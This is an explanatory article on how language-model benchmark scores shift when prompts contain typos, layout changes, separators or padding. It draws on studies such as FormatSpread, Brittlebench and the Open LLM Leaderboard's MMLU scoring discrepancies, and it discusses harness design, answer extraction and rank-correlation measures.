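# How Far Benchmark Scores of Language Models Hold When Prompts Are Malformed or Unexpected

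## How a question becomes a score, and where a prompt can go wrong

A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every fragment that might come next. To compare models, researchers give each one the same set of questions with known answers, called a benchmark. A model's benchmark score is the percentage it answers correctly. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

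A benchmark score usually comes from one wording and one layout of each question, but people who use the models misspell words, paste in half a sentence, bury the question under an email thread or press enter too early. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) counts stability under "unforeseen or malformed prompts" as part of what makes a model robust. Many experiments have measured how answers and scores change when a prompt accidentally departs from the expected form. (Deliberate attacks on models are a separate subject.) The changes can be large, and researchers disagree about what they show. A score may describe a model and a prompt together, the scoring rules may be at fault, steady averages may hide changes in individual answers, or some broken prompts may call for something other than an answer. Following this dispute requires some knowledge of how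 a question becomes a score.

### One item, from file to score

An item is one question in a benchmark together with its accepted answer. Here is one that will serve throughout:

> Pens cost 2 euros for 3. How much do 12 pens cost?
>
> A. 6 euros
> B. 8 euros
> C. 18 euros
> D. 24 euros

Twelve pens make four groups of three, so the answer is 8 euros, option B. The wrong options match plausible mistakes. Overlooking "for 3" gives 24, and inverting the ratio gives 18.

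Each benchmark item is stored as a line in a data file. A harness is the software that turns items into prompts, calls the model and scores its replies. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe a widely used one, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which they maintain. It first inserts the item into a prompt template, the fixed text and layout that all items of a benchmark share. In the MMLU style, the prompt contains the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:", and the harness looks for a letter. In the cloze style, the prompt omits the options and ends after "Answer:", and the harness checks which option's text the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Biderman and colleagues tried both styles on a set of easy science questions with GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from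 2022. It scored 72.4% in the cloze style and 26.5% in the MMLU style, which is about what blind guessing among four options yields. They concluded from the model's output that it was failing to follow the lettered format.

The harness often places a few worked examples, which are other items with their answers filled in, before the item being tested. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) writes the whole input as [P, E, x], where P is the instruction, E the worked examples and x the item. Because P stays the same while x changes, a defect in P affects every item in the benchmark, whereas a typo in x affects only one. The choice of E matters too, and testers commonly hold it fixed. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), for example, picks the worked examples with a fixed random seed so that every model gets the same ones.

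For a conversational model, the harness must also apply the model's chat template, the special markers that separate system, user and assistant turns. Each model family has its own markers, and if a harness omits them or uses the wrong ones, the fault lies in the test rather than the model. Finally, a tokenizer splits the finished text into tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with a number, so the model receives only numbers.

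The next step depends on the scoring method. Under log-likelihood scoring, the harness records the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without having the model write a reply. Suppose that after "Answer:" the probabilities are 0.12 for A, 0.41 for B, 0.09 for C and 0.36 for D. (These figures, like all the figures for the pens, are invented.) The harness records B and counts the item as correct. It would also have recorded B if the probabilities had been 0.97 for B and 0.01 for D.

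When an option runs to several tokens, its probability is a product, and harnesses add logarithms instead:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the option. No term can exceed zero, so a longer option tends to get a lower total. Suppose the harness scores the text of the options, and option D reads "24 euros in total". The log-probabilities of the two tokens in "8 euros" might sum to −1.3 and those of the four tokens in option D to −1.6, so "8 euros" wins. A common correction divides each sum by its number of tokens, giving −0.65 and −0.40, so option D wins with the same model and prompt. Biderman and colleagues list two further corrections, one that divides the sum by the option's length in bytes and another that subtracts the option's log-probability when the question is absent.

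The alternative is to let the model write a reply and then use a fixed rule, such as a text pattern, to find the final answer. This is called answer extraction. Suppose the reply is "Four groups of three, so 4 × 2 = 8 euros." A rule that searches for "The answer is" followed by a letter finds nothing and marks the item wrong. A rule that takes the last number in the reply finds 8 and marks it right, but the same rule would take 12 from "You would pay 8 euros for all 12" and mark it wrong. Biderman and colleagues call extraction "often a highly imperfect solution", because models phrase their replies differently and a pattern that suits one model penalises another. They add that without the extraction code and the raw replies, nobody can tell whether a model got the answer wrong or only the format.

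Some testers use a judge model, a second language model that marks the reply correct or incorrect. This handles free phrasing better but is circular, because the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the same kind of model as the one being tested.

The tester's choice of method depends largely on the model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), log-likelihood scoring is more common during pretraining, before a model has learned to answer questions in a set form, and matching the written answer is standard afterwards. Many commercial services also withhold the probabilities, so outside testers can score only the written replies. To produce a written reply, a harness can have the model take the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding) or draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities (sampling). Sampling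 adds run-to-run variation, meaning that the same prompt can produce different replies.

Each item now has a score of 1 or 0, and the harness averages these scores. The official MMLU script averages over all questions together. Biderman and colleagues report that averaging within each of the 57 subjects first, and then across subjects, changes the result by several percentage points.

### The pens question in other forms

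A perturbation is a change made to a prompt to see whether the result changes. Here are six perturbations of the pens item.

| Change | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | Pesn cost 2 euors for 3. How mcuh do 12 pens csot? | 8 euros |
| New option labels | The original question, with options i, ii, iii and iv | 8 euros, now option ii |
| Rewording | A shop charges 2 euros for every 3 pens. What would 12 pens come to? | 8 euros |
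| Irrelevant text | The shop has a green door and opened in 1987. Pens cost 2 euros for 3. How much do 12 pens cost? | 8 euros |
| Missing price | Pens cost euros for 3. How much do 12 pens cost? | None |
| Random characters | xq7 ;vRt 0pl#z wuu 9d~k | None |

New labels, new wording and the remark about the green door each produce a different but valid form of the same question. The misspelt version is damaged but recoverable, because a reader can confidently restore the original question, and 8 euros is still the right answer. If the price is missing or noise has replaced the text, the prompt has no answerable question.

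The missing price is the more misleading of the two unanswerable cases because the prompt still looks like an arithmetic problem. Each of the four options is correct for some price (1.50, 2, 4.50 or 6 euros for three pens), so nothing in the prompt favours one over another. But the data file still lists B as the answer, and a harness with no record of the damage will give a point to a model that guesses B. There is a separate dispute over whether the model should abstain on such a prompt, which means declining to answer, flagging the defect or asking for clarification.

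A meaning-preserving change leaves the correct answer, and the information needed to reach it, unchanged. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test suite that applies perturbations to existing benchmarks, uses essentially this criterion, which both the typos and the rewording meet. A malformed prompt has a defect of form or content, such as the typos, the missing price or the random characters. An unforeseen prompt is any prompt, defective or not, in a form that the benchmark's template does not cover. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or score change under meaning-preserving changes only, so it does not include a difference between the answers to the original prompt and to the random characters.

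The boundaries in the table are less firm than they look. A typo that turns "for 3" into "for 8" produces a clear, well-formed question whose answer is 3 euros, so a reader couldn't spot the error. A program that adds typos to a benchmark therefore has to leave the digits unchanged, or somebody has to check its output.

Published test suites mostly sort perturbations instead by the part of the prompt they change. Romanou and colleagues distinguish changes to words, stray characters added at either end, added context such as a persona, and paraphrase. Zhu and colleagues sort by level, from single characters up to whole sentences and meaning. These groupings help locate a weakness, but they don't settle what a correct response would be, which has to be decided before a score can be judged.

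The usual starting point for tests of this kind is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted from software engineering in *Beyond Accuracy*. Their invariance test applies a change that should not matter, such as swapping two neighbouring letters ("thanks" to "thakns"), and counts how often the system's output changes, so it needs no answer key. Across five systems that classified the sentiment of tweets, the letter swap changed between 3.8% and 10.4% of the outputs. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) used the idea in a comparison of 30 language models, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, known as HELM. They applied mild, natural changes such as misspellings and altered capitalisation, and scored each item by the model's worst result across its versions. For right-or-wrong items, this gives worst-case accuracy, the share of items answered correctly under every tested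 version of the prompt. On questions about stories, this measure lowered the score of TNLG v2, a large model of the time, from 72.6% to 38.9%. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's perturbations to newer language models.

### Why a small change can alter a reply at all

A typo such as "pesn" for "pens" hardly slows a human reader, but it changes the input a model receives. A tokenizer might have a single token for "pens" but have to build "pesn" from two, "p" and "esn", so the model receives different numbers, and more of them. Because the model computes every probability from all the tokens before it, the typo affects every later position, including the one after "Answer:" where the harness reads off the letters.

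The effect there is usually small. Say the typos lower the probability of B from 0.41 to 0.37 and raise that of D from 0.36 to 0.40. These changes are slight, but D is now ahead, so the item goes from right to wrong. Such a change on the same item, in either direction, is called a flip. If B had started at 0.97, a change of the same size would not have affected the answer. A flip therefore shows that the prompt had some influence and that the model was already close to undecided. Because a flip always changes the item's score by a whole point, the score doesn't indicate how large the change inside the model was.

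When a model writes out a reply, a small change in the prompt can alter its choice of token at any step. If the model is almost equally likely to open with "12 ÷ 3" or "12 × 2", a stray character may decide which it writes, and every later token depends on that choice. When tokens are sampled, either opening can appear even if the prompt stays the same, so chance has to be treated separately.

Even a single extra space in the prompt can affect the score. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so " B" and "B" are different tokens. If the template ends in "Answer: " with a trailing space, the model must produce "B" after a separate space token, a sequence that may have been rare in its training text. Biderman and colleagues avoid this by moving any trailing space from the prompt to the start of the option.

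Some experimental evidence supports blaming tokenization. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) compares an ordinary tokenizer-based model with one that builds up each word from its bytes, on tasks where the two had performed about equally well. It tests both on prompts with a tenth of the characters in each word scrambled, replaced or deleted, and on prompts written entirely in capitals. The byte-based model lost less accuracy in every test, and with capitals the tokenizer-based model lost three times as much. In one example, the prompt stopped in the middle of a word, "The quick brown fox jumps over the la". The byte-based model completed it with "zy dog", while the other produced "la la la la". The byte-based model's own developers ran the comparison, and their model also lost accuracy, so tokenization looks like part of the explanation but probably not all of it.

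Near-ties can explain why answers change, but not why accuracy falls. Romanou and colleagues found that typos and spacing errors consistently lower accuracy, whereas random changes in answers would also turn some wrong answers right. Kumar and Mishra suggest that models are overfitted to the instruction formats in their training data, or rely on superficial cues that a small change removes. Either would explain why an odd prompt lowers accuracy as well as changing answers. This explanation fits rewording less well, since a paraphrase may be as ordinary as the original, or more so.

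### Measuring the change

Suppose a tester runs one model on the same items under five prompt templates and gets scores of 70%, 72%, 68%, 61% and 74%. Studies of prompt sensitivity often use four measures, three of which can be calculated from these scores.

Mean accuracy is the average, here 69%. The range is the best result minus the worst, here 13 percentage points. Romanou and colleagues report the range for each group of perturbations, along with the drop from the unaltered prompt to the worst version. If the unaltered prompt scored 72%, that drop is 11 points. Adding templates can widen the range but never narrow it, so a study with fifty templates will tend to find a larger range than one with five, even for the same model. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the mean, is less affected by the number of templates. The five results lie 1, 3, −1, −8 and 5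 points from the mean, and the squares of these distances add up to 100. Dividing by four, one less than the number of results, gives 25, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of 5 points. Much of it comes from the template that scored 61%.

All three describe one model. To find out whether a change of prompt alters the order of several models, researchers use Spearman rank correlation. They rank the models under each version of the prompt, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, and compute

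ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and no two models tie. The result is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is exactly reversed. Take six models, and let a new template swap two neighbours, say the third and the fourth. Each of them has moved one place, so Σd² = 1 + 1 = 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. If every model swaps with a neighbour, so that first and second, third and fourth, and fifth and sixth all trade places, ρ is still 0.83. If the leader drops to last and the others each move up one, it is 0.14.

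With six models, 0.94 is the highest value short of perfect agreement. Romanou and colleagues compare six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and average the correlation over several benchmarks. The average can be a figure such as 0.95 because the order stayed the same on some benchmarks and changed on others. The formula gives 0.94 for any single swap between neighboring models, whether they trade fifth and sixth place or first and second.

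## The case that a score depends on the prompt as well as the model

Suppose model X scores 72% on a benchmark and model Y scores 70%. The tester then replaces the colons in the prompt template with dashes, changing nothing else, and X drops to 66% while Y rises to 71%. If such a small change can move a score by more than the gap between the models, neither 72% nor 66% can be taken as X's ability. Each score describes X with one particular template, and X's lead in the first test depended on the punctuation.

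An obvious reply is that testers give every model the same template, so its effect should cancel out. That depends on what kind of effect it is. Write the score of model m under prompt p as

S(m, p) = a(m) + b(p) + c(m, p)

The term a is the part of the score that depends only on the model, b is the effect the prompt has on all models alike, and c is any further effect it has on this model. Comparing two models under one prompt removes b but leaves c. If c were always zero, a single template would put the models in the right order with the right gaps, even if the scores were somewhat arbitrary. Large swings between prompts therefore undermine a ranking only if they differ from model to model, as they do for X and Y.

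### Searching for the best and worst layout

LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, scored 76 percentage points higher with one prompt layout than with another on the same task. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) reported this gap, the best-known figure in the debate, in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They built a tool called FormatSpread, which generates layouts that an ordinary user might plausibly choose and searches them for those with the highest and lowest scores.

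The generator is a small grammar. It treats a layout as a series of fields, each with a label, a separator and a slot for the text. Under its rules, these two layouts of the pens question are equivalent:

> Question: Pens cost 2 euros for 3. How much do 12 pens cost?
> Answer:

> QUESTION - Pens cost 2 euros for 3. How much do 12 pens cost?
> ANSWER -

The grammar can change capitals, separators, spacing and the style of numbering. It cannot replace "Question" with "Problem", since a synonym might shift the meaning. If the option labels change from A and B to I and II, any mention of them in the instruction changes too. Other rules exclude combinations that nobody would write, such as a line break after each label when the fields are all on one line. This standard for a harmless change is stricter than one that allows typos or rewording, because every word stays the same.

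Testing 320 layouts on 2,500 items each would take 800,000 calls to the model. To avoid this, Sclar and colleagues treat the search as a gambler's problem, in which each layout is a slot machine with an unknown payout and the aim is to find the best machine in few plays. For each layout, the program keeps a probability distribution over its true accuracy, a Beta distribution with mean α/(α + β). At each step it draws a random number from every layout's distribution and tests the layout with the highest draw on a batch of fresh items. It then adds the number of right answers to that layout's α and the number of wrong answers to its β.

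If the benchmark's original layout scores 60%, every layout starts with α = 7.5 and β = 5, which give a mean of 60%. If a layout gets 15 of its first 20 items right, its values become 22.5 and 10, its mean rises to 69%, and the program will probably test it again soon. Layouts that do badly get few further tests. After using half the budget, the program keeps its counts but switches from picking the highest draw to picking the lowest, to find the worst layout. This method, Thompson sampling, estimated the gap between the best and worst layouts to within two points using 5% of the 800,000 calls.

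Sclar and colleagues tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The 76-point gap is an extreme, but with ten random layouts per task, the median gap across models and tasks was 7.5 points, which is larger than many differences between competing models. With 320 layouts, LLaMA-2-70B had a median gap of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5, a commercial model of the time, had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2.

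In one task, the model had to sort passages into four types of stereotype. When Sclar and colleagues scored it by ranking the options by probability, accuracy was 4.3% with the labels "passage:" and "answer:" and 82.6% with the colons removed. Guessing would give about 25%, so a lack of knowledge alone can't explain the 4.3%. The colons must have pushed the model systematically towards wrong options. This is the best kind of evidence that a score depends on the prompt, because anyone who had tested only the layout with colons would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task. When they instead checked whether the written reply began with the right answer, the order reversed, with 61.2% for the layout with colons and 33.2% for the one without. Which layout does better therefore depends on the scoring method.

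The study also has evidence on c, the effect that differs between models. If the effect of layout is mostly shared, a layout that beats another for one model should usually do so for other models too. Sclar and colleagues found that the same layout was better for both LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B in 57% of pairs of layouts, and for both Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version in 61%. Chance would give 50%. Layouts also changed which model won. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points under a different one, so reversals this large usually did not happen. In 76% of the reversals that did occur, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items, so sampling error is a poor explanation for most of them.

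A safe layout is also hard to find through small improvements. The researchers took chains of three layouts, each one small edit away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did in about a third of cases, which is what they would expect if the three layouts were in random order.

They recommended reporting a range over plausible layouts when comparing models. They did not call single-layout scores useless. Someone who builds a product with one template can reasonably test only that template, because the product's users will get exactly that combination of model and prompt.

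Grammar and word choice also affect scores. In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) varied the grammar of instructions and found that prompts transferred poorly between models. The model OPT-30B averaged 82.3% with questions about film reviews such as "May you find this movie review positive?", but only 66.0% when "might" replaced "may". Both wordings are odd English, but the difference between them doesn't obviously explain a 16-point drop. However, all these models date from 2023 or earlier, and several were not trained to follow instructions.

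### Thirty characters between the examples

In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), Su, Zhang and colleagues tested later models with an even smaller change. They changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, which is usually a line break. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, a comma, a hash sign and an exclamation mark. The gap in score between the best and worst characters, in percentage points, was as follows:

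| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

On MMLU the effect is large for every model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it is under three points for two of the four models. The range can also be misleading about the effect of a typical character. Gemma's range on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, is 16.4 points only because the question mark gave 65.0%, while the other 29 characters gave between 79.0% and 81.4%. Gemma's results on MMLU are spread across the whole range.

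GPT-4o had the widest range on MMLU, from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign. Comparing this range with those of the open models is unreliable, because Su and colleagues scored the open models by log-likelihood but had to extract GPT-4o's answers from written replies. The harness's standard extraction rule failed, so they wrote their own, and GPT-4o may have lost some points because the new rule missed its answers.

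The paper's full MMLU results show that changing this one character can change which model leads when scores are close. They don't fully support its broader claim that a tester can put any model in the lead this way. Among the three smaller models, Qwen comes first with 25 of the characters and Gemma with five. Llama-3.1-8B can come first only if the tester gives the models different characters. Llama-3.1-70B beats all three with every character, by at least 12 points.

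When models score close together, even sensible choices can still rank them differently. With a line break, Gemma scores 54.0%, Qwen 52.5% and Llama-3.1-8B 52.0%, which are roughly equal. With an exclamation mark, which Su and colleagues also recommend, the scores are 60.2%, 65.0% and 48.0%. Qwen gains 12.5 points from the change while Llama loses four, so the effect is c rather than b in the terms used above.

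Perhaps the models can't tell where one example ends and the next begins. To test this, the researchers added a line to the prompt that named the separator. Average accuracy on MMLU across all 30 characters rose by 14.2 points for Qwen and by 2.9 for each of the Llama models. Qwen's range fell from 23.5 to 15.7 points, but the larger Llama's stayed at about 16 and the smaller one's only fell from 18.3 to 17.5. Uncertainty about the separator seems to explain a good part of the effect for Qwen and a small part for Llama.

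Another experiment suggests how separators affect accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B had to look up an entry in a short list of keys and values in the prompt, and its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. A measure of how much weight the model gave to the correct key was 25% higher with a line break than with a space. So the separator affected which parts of the prompt the model used, and did more than tip the final choice between two nearly equal answers.

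One result in the paper counts against this case, because it suggests that large swings in score are not inevitable, even in a small model. Su and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary instruction data and a second copy on the same data with random separators in its chat template. They report that the random separators did not help, but the ordinary copy already stayed between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU across all 30 characters, which left little room to improve. Without a figure from before the training, it is unclear whether the training made the model so steady.

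### Brittlebench: many changes, eight benchmarks

FormatSpread and the separator study each concern one kind of change. Romanou and colleagues set out to cover many kinds at once. (Their team at Meta shares a member, Mark Ibrahim, with the separator study, so the two are not fully independent.) The four groups in Brittlebench contain 15 perturbations:

- **Changes to words:** typos, deleted stopwords (small words such as "of"), spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words and split words.
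- **Padding:** quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends of the prompt.
- **Added context:** a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrase:** new words, new sentence structure or a free rewording, all written by GPT-4o.

They applied these to six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. They also used GSM8K (school maths problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). The models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

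By default, each word has a 50% chance of a typo, and padding adds five characters at each end, so the researchers had to show that the questions were still answerable. A judge model, GPT-5, compared 2,400 altered questions with their originals, covering typos, deleted stopwords, merged words and split words. It found five in which the change had removed or altered something essential, for example by breaking up "greater than". Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and the judge's labels matched theirs in 94% of cases. This is fairly good evidence that a careful reader could still reach the listed answer, but it does not show that the altered questions are as easy to read as the originals.

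The next table gives each model's average accuracy on the six multiple-choice benchmarks without worked examples, and its drop in percentage points for each group.

| Model | Unaltered | Words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
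| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damage to words lowers every model's score by a similar amount. Padding affects some models much more than others, and paraphrasing has little effect on any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues point out that the paraphrases might be easier than the originals, because a language model wrote them in standard, uniform language.

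Every drop in the table comes from the worst perturbation in its group, so the figures overstate the effect of a typical change. Claude Opus 4.5's drop of 6.5 points on words comes from runs of extra spaces, but its average drop over the six changes to words is 3.2 points. Padding with quotation marks lowered its score, while padding with extra spaces or line breaks raised it, so padding did no harm on average. The group for words also has six changes while the others have three, which tends to make its worst drop larger. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the drop on words ran from 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and from 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude, so it is unclear from the table which model is steadier.

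The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to save computation. It scored 74.0% on unaltered questions, below the 75.7% of Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model. GPT-5's results show that it is sensitive to altered questions in this setting, but they are weak evidence of how it behaves with more reasoning.

The largest drop in the table, 21.6 points, is the hardest to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.9% with quotation marks around the prompt, and 10.7% with worked examples as well. Both scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The model had to put its chosen letter inside an answer tag, and the harness read only that tag, so replies without a readable tag are a likely cause of scores this low. If so, the quotation marks made the model worse at following the reply format, which a user might care about, but not necessarily worse at answering the questions.

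Combining two perturbations usually lowered scores further. The researchers tested pairs only on Qwen3-8B with the MMLU benchmark, where some combinations lowered the score by up to about 45%. The order of the two changes also affected the result. For comparison, the scores of the models in that test differed by roughly 2 to 10 points when the prompts were unaltered. Nobody has shown that these combinations, at these intensities, are common in real prompts.

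On the programming benchmark HumanEval, changes to words in the prompt cut Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the damage into its code, writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number", and such code won't run even when its logic is right. These results are weaker evidence about harmless changes than the others, because a space inside a name is a real error in code and the check on meaning covered only the multiple-choice benchmarks. The two models tested on GSM8K responded quite differently. Padding lowered Qwen-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5% but Llama-3.3-70B's only from 53.8% to 49.2%, and added context raised Llama's score to 65.6%.

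### When the order of the models changes

A single perturbation changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, where a case is one perturbation on one benchmark. This count excludes the two commercial models. The figure is not enough on its own to measure how unreliable rankings are, because it includes even swaps between models with almost equal scores and doesn't show how often rerunning the original prompts would change the order.

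The rank correlations that Romanou and colleagues report are more informative. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation with the original ranking of models was 0.91 after they added spaces around punctuation, 0.82 after typos, 0.67 after quotation marks and 0.63 after line breaks. Swapping every model with a neighbour in the ranking would still give 0.83, so adding line breaks did more than reorder models with similar scores.

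The averages over the six benchmarks show why some changes disturb the order of the models more than others. Typos lower the scores of the six open models by between 7.1 and 9.3 points each. This is almost entirely a shared effect, b, and the order of the averages stays the same. Quotation marks lower the score of Qwen3-32B by 4.6 points, Qwen3-4B by 7.2 and Qwen3-8B by 16.5, so Qwen3-8B goes from almost three points ahead of Qwen3-4B to more than six behind. Both changes lower scores substantially, but only the quotation marks make the choice of template matter much for comparing these two models, so the size of a drop is a poor guide to whether a ranking will hold.

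### Does written reasoning help?

A model that reasons step by step might recover from damage to a prompt that would mislead it in a quick answer. To test this, the researchers used chain-of-thought prompting, asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its reasoning before answering. They ran it on the six multiple-choice benchmarks with typos, deleted stopwords and extra spaces.

Chain-of-thought reasoning raised accuracy overall, with Claude answering 4.1% of the questions correctly only with it and 1.7% correctly only without it. But it gave little protection against the perturbations, which lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without chain-of-thought (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%). The difference of 0.41 points is about 15% of the drop without chain-of-thought and, with nearly 250,000 answers, is statistically significant. A judge model also rated the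 written reasoning slightly lower when the prompt was damaged, which may partly explain why reasoning didn't help more.

Claude's unaltered score is 92.0% here but 78.6% in the earlier table, probably for two reasons. The chain-of-thought analysis leaves out every question for which the harness could not extract an answer. It also pools all questions, so large benchmarks count for more, whereas the table weights the six benchmarks equally. The same three perturbations also lowered Claude's score less here, by 2.8 points on average compared with 5.1 in the table. If unreadable answers explain much of that difference, then part of the apparent sensitivity in the table is a failure to give answers in the required form.

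### How much of the variation comes from the prompt?

Besides reporting drops in scores, Romanou and colleagues try to measure what share of a model's successes and failures depends on the prompt. Some items are hard for a model however the tester words them, while its success on others changes with the wording. Their method separates the two by splitting the variance in the model's results into a part due to the item and a part due to the prompt.

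The table shows four invented items, each in four versions, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the last two columns, q is the share of an item's versions that the model got right, and q(1 − q) is the variance within that item.

| Item | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | q | q(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trains | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
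| Tiles | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Clocks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 16 answers are right. For values that are all 0 or 1, the variance is the share of ones times the share of zeros, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It splits exactly into two parts:

Q(1 − Q) = average of (q − Q)² + average of q(1 − q)

where Q is the overall accuracy and both averages run over the items. The first part is item difficulty, meaning how far the items differ from one another. Here it is (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125. The second part is prompt sensitivity, (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/4, also 0.125. Prompt sensitivity therefore accounts for 50% of the variance. To get one figure for each model, Romanou and colleagues add up each part over the benchmarks before dividing. They report roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

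The "half of the variance" figure describes individual answers, so it can't be used to predict how far a benchmark score will move. In the invented table, the model scores 50% under every version because each gain on one item offsets a loss on another. A tester who looked only at the scores would see no sensitivity.

The share of variance within items also doesn't show how many answers are unstable. A model might get 98 of 100 items right under every version and the other two right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 99%, so the total variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The part within items is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, which again is about 50%. This model is very reliable, yet it has the same share as one whose answers are unstable on half of the items.

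A full version of the formula has a third part, for chance differences between repeated runs of the same prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of the prompt only once, so the prompt part includes any such differences, and they acknowledge that their figure is an upper bound. The overestimate may be small for Claude, because they set its temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero, but a single run can't confirm this.

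The prompt share can be misleading, because it can approach 100% even for a guesser that ignores the prompt. If the guesser chooses at random among four options, with a fresh guess for every version of every item, then over many versions it gets each item right about a quarter of the time. So q is close to 0.25 for every item, and nearly all of the variance, 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, lies within items. With only 15 versions, luck makes some items look easier than others, and the expected share is 1 − 1/15, or 93%. If the guesser always chose B instead, its share would be zero, but its accuracy would be the same on a test whose right answers fall evenly on the four letters.

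This matters for MMLU and GPQA, where prompt sensitivity made up more than half of the variance. The researchers suggest that many models are now similarly competent on these benchmarks and differ mainly in how consistently they answer across prompts. Guessing is at least as plausible an explanation for GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. The two explanations predict different values of q on the unstable items. A competent model that occasionally fails on a damaged prompt should get such an item right under most versions, while a model that is guessing should get it right under about one in four.

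## The case that scoring rules create much of the instability

A harness can mark a right answer wrong because it doesn't recognise the form of the reply. If the form of the reply changes with the prompt, a new template will change the score even though the model solves as many questions as before. Some researchers think much of the reported prompt sensitivity arises this way.

If we ignore wrong answers that the harness credits by mistake, the score is

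S = a × r

where a is the share of items that the model answers correctly and r is the share of those correct answers that the harness recognises. Suppose a is 85% under each of three templates. If r is always 80%, the score is always 68%, which is too low but perfectly steady. If r is 100%, 90% and 60%, the scores are 85%, 76.5% and 51%. A scoring rule therefore creates instability only if its misses depend on the template, and it changes the order of the models only if they also depend on the model.

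### Three ways to score MMLU

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Analytics India Magazine reported that LLaMA beat its rival Falcon in a separate test by Yao Fu of the Allen Institute.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* attributed the differences in scores to testers using different programs to run the same benchmark. The original program, from MMLU's creators, takes whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability. HELM takes the model's most probable next token, whatever it is, and gives a point only if that token is the right letter. At the time, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full options,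 letter and text together.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

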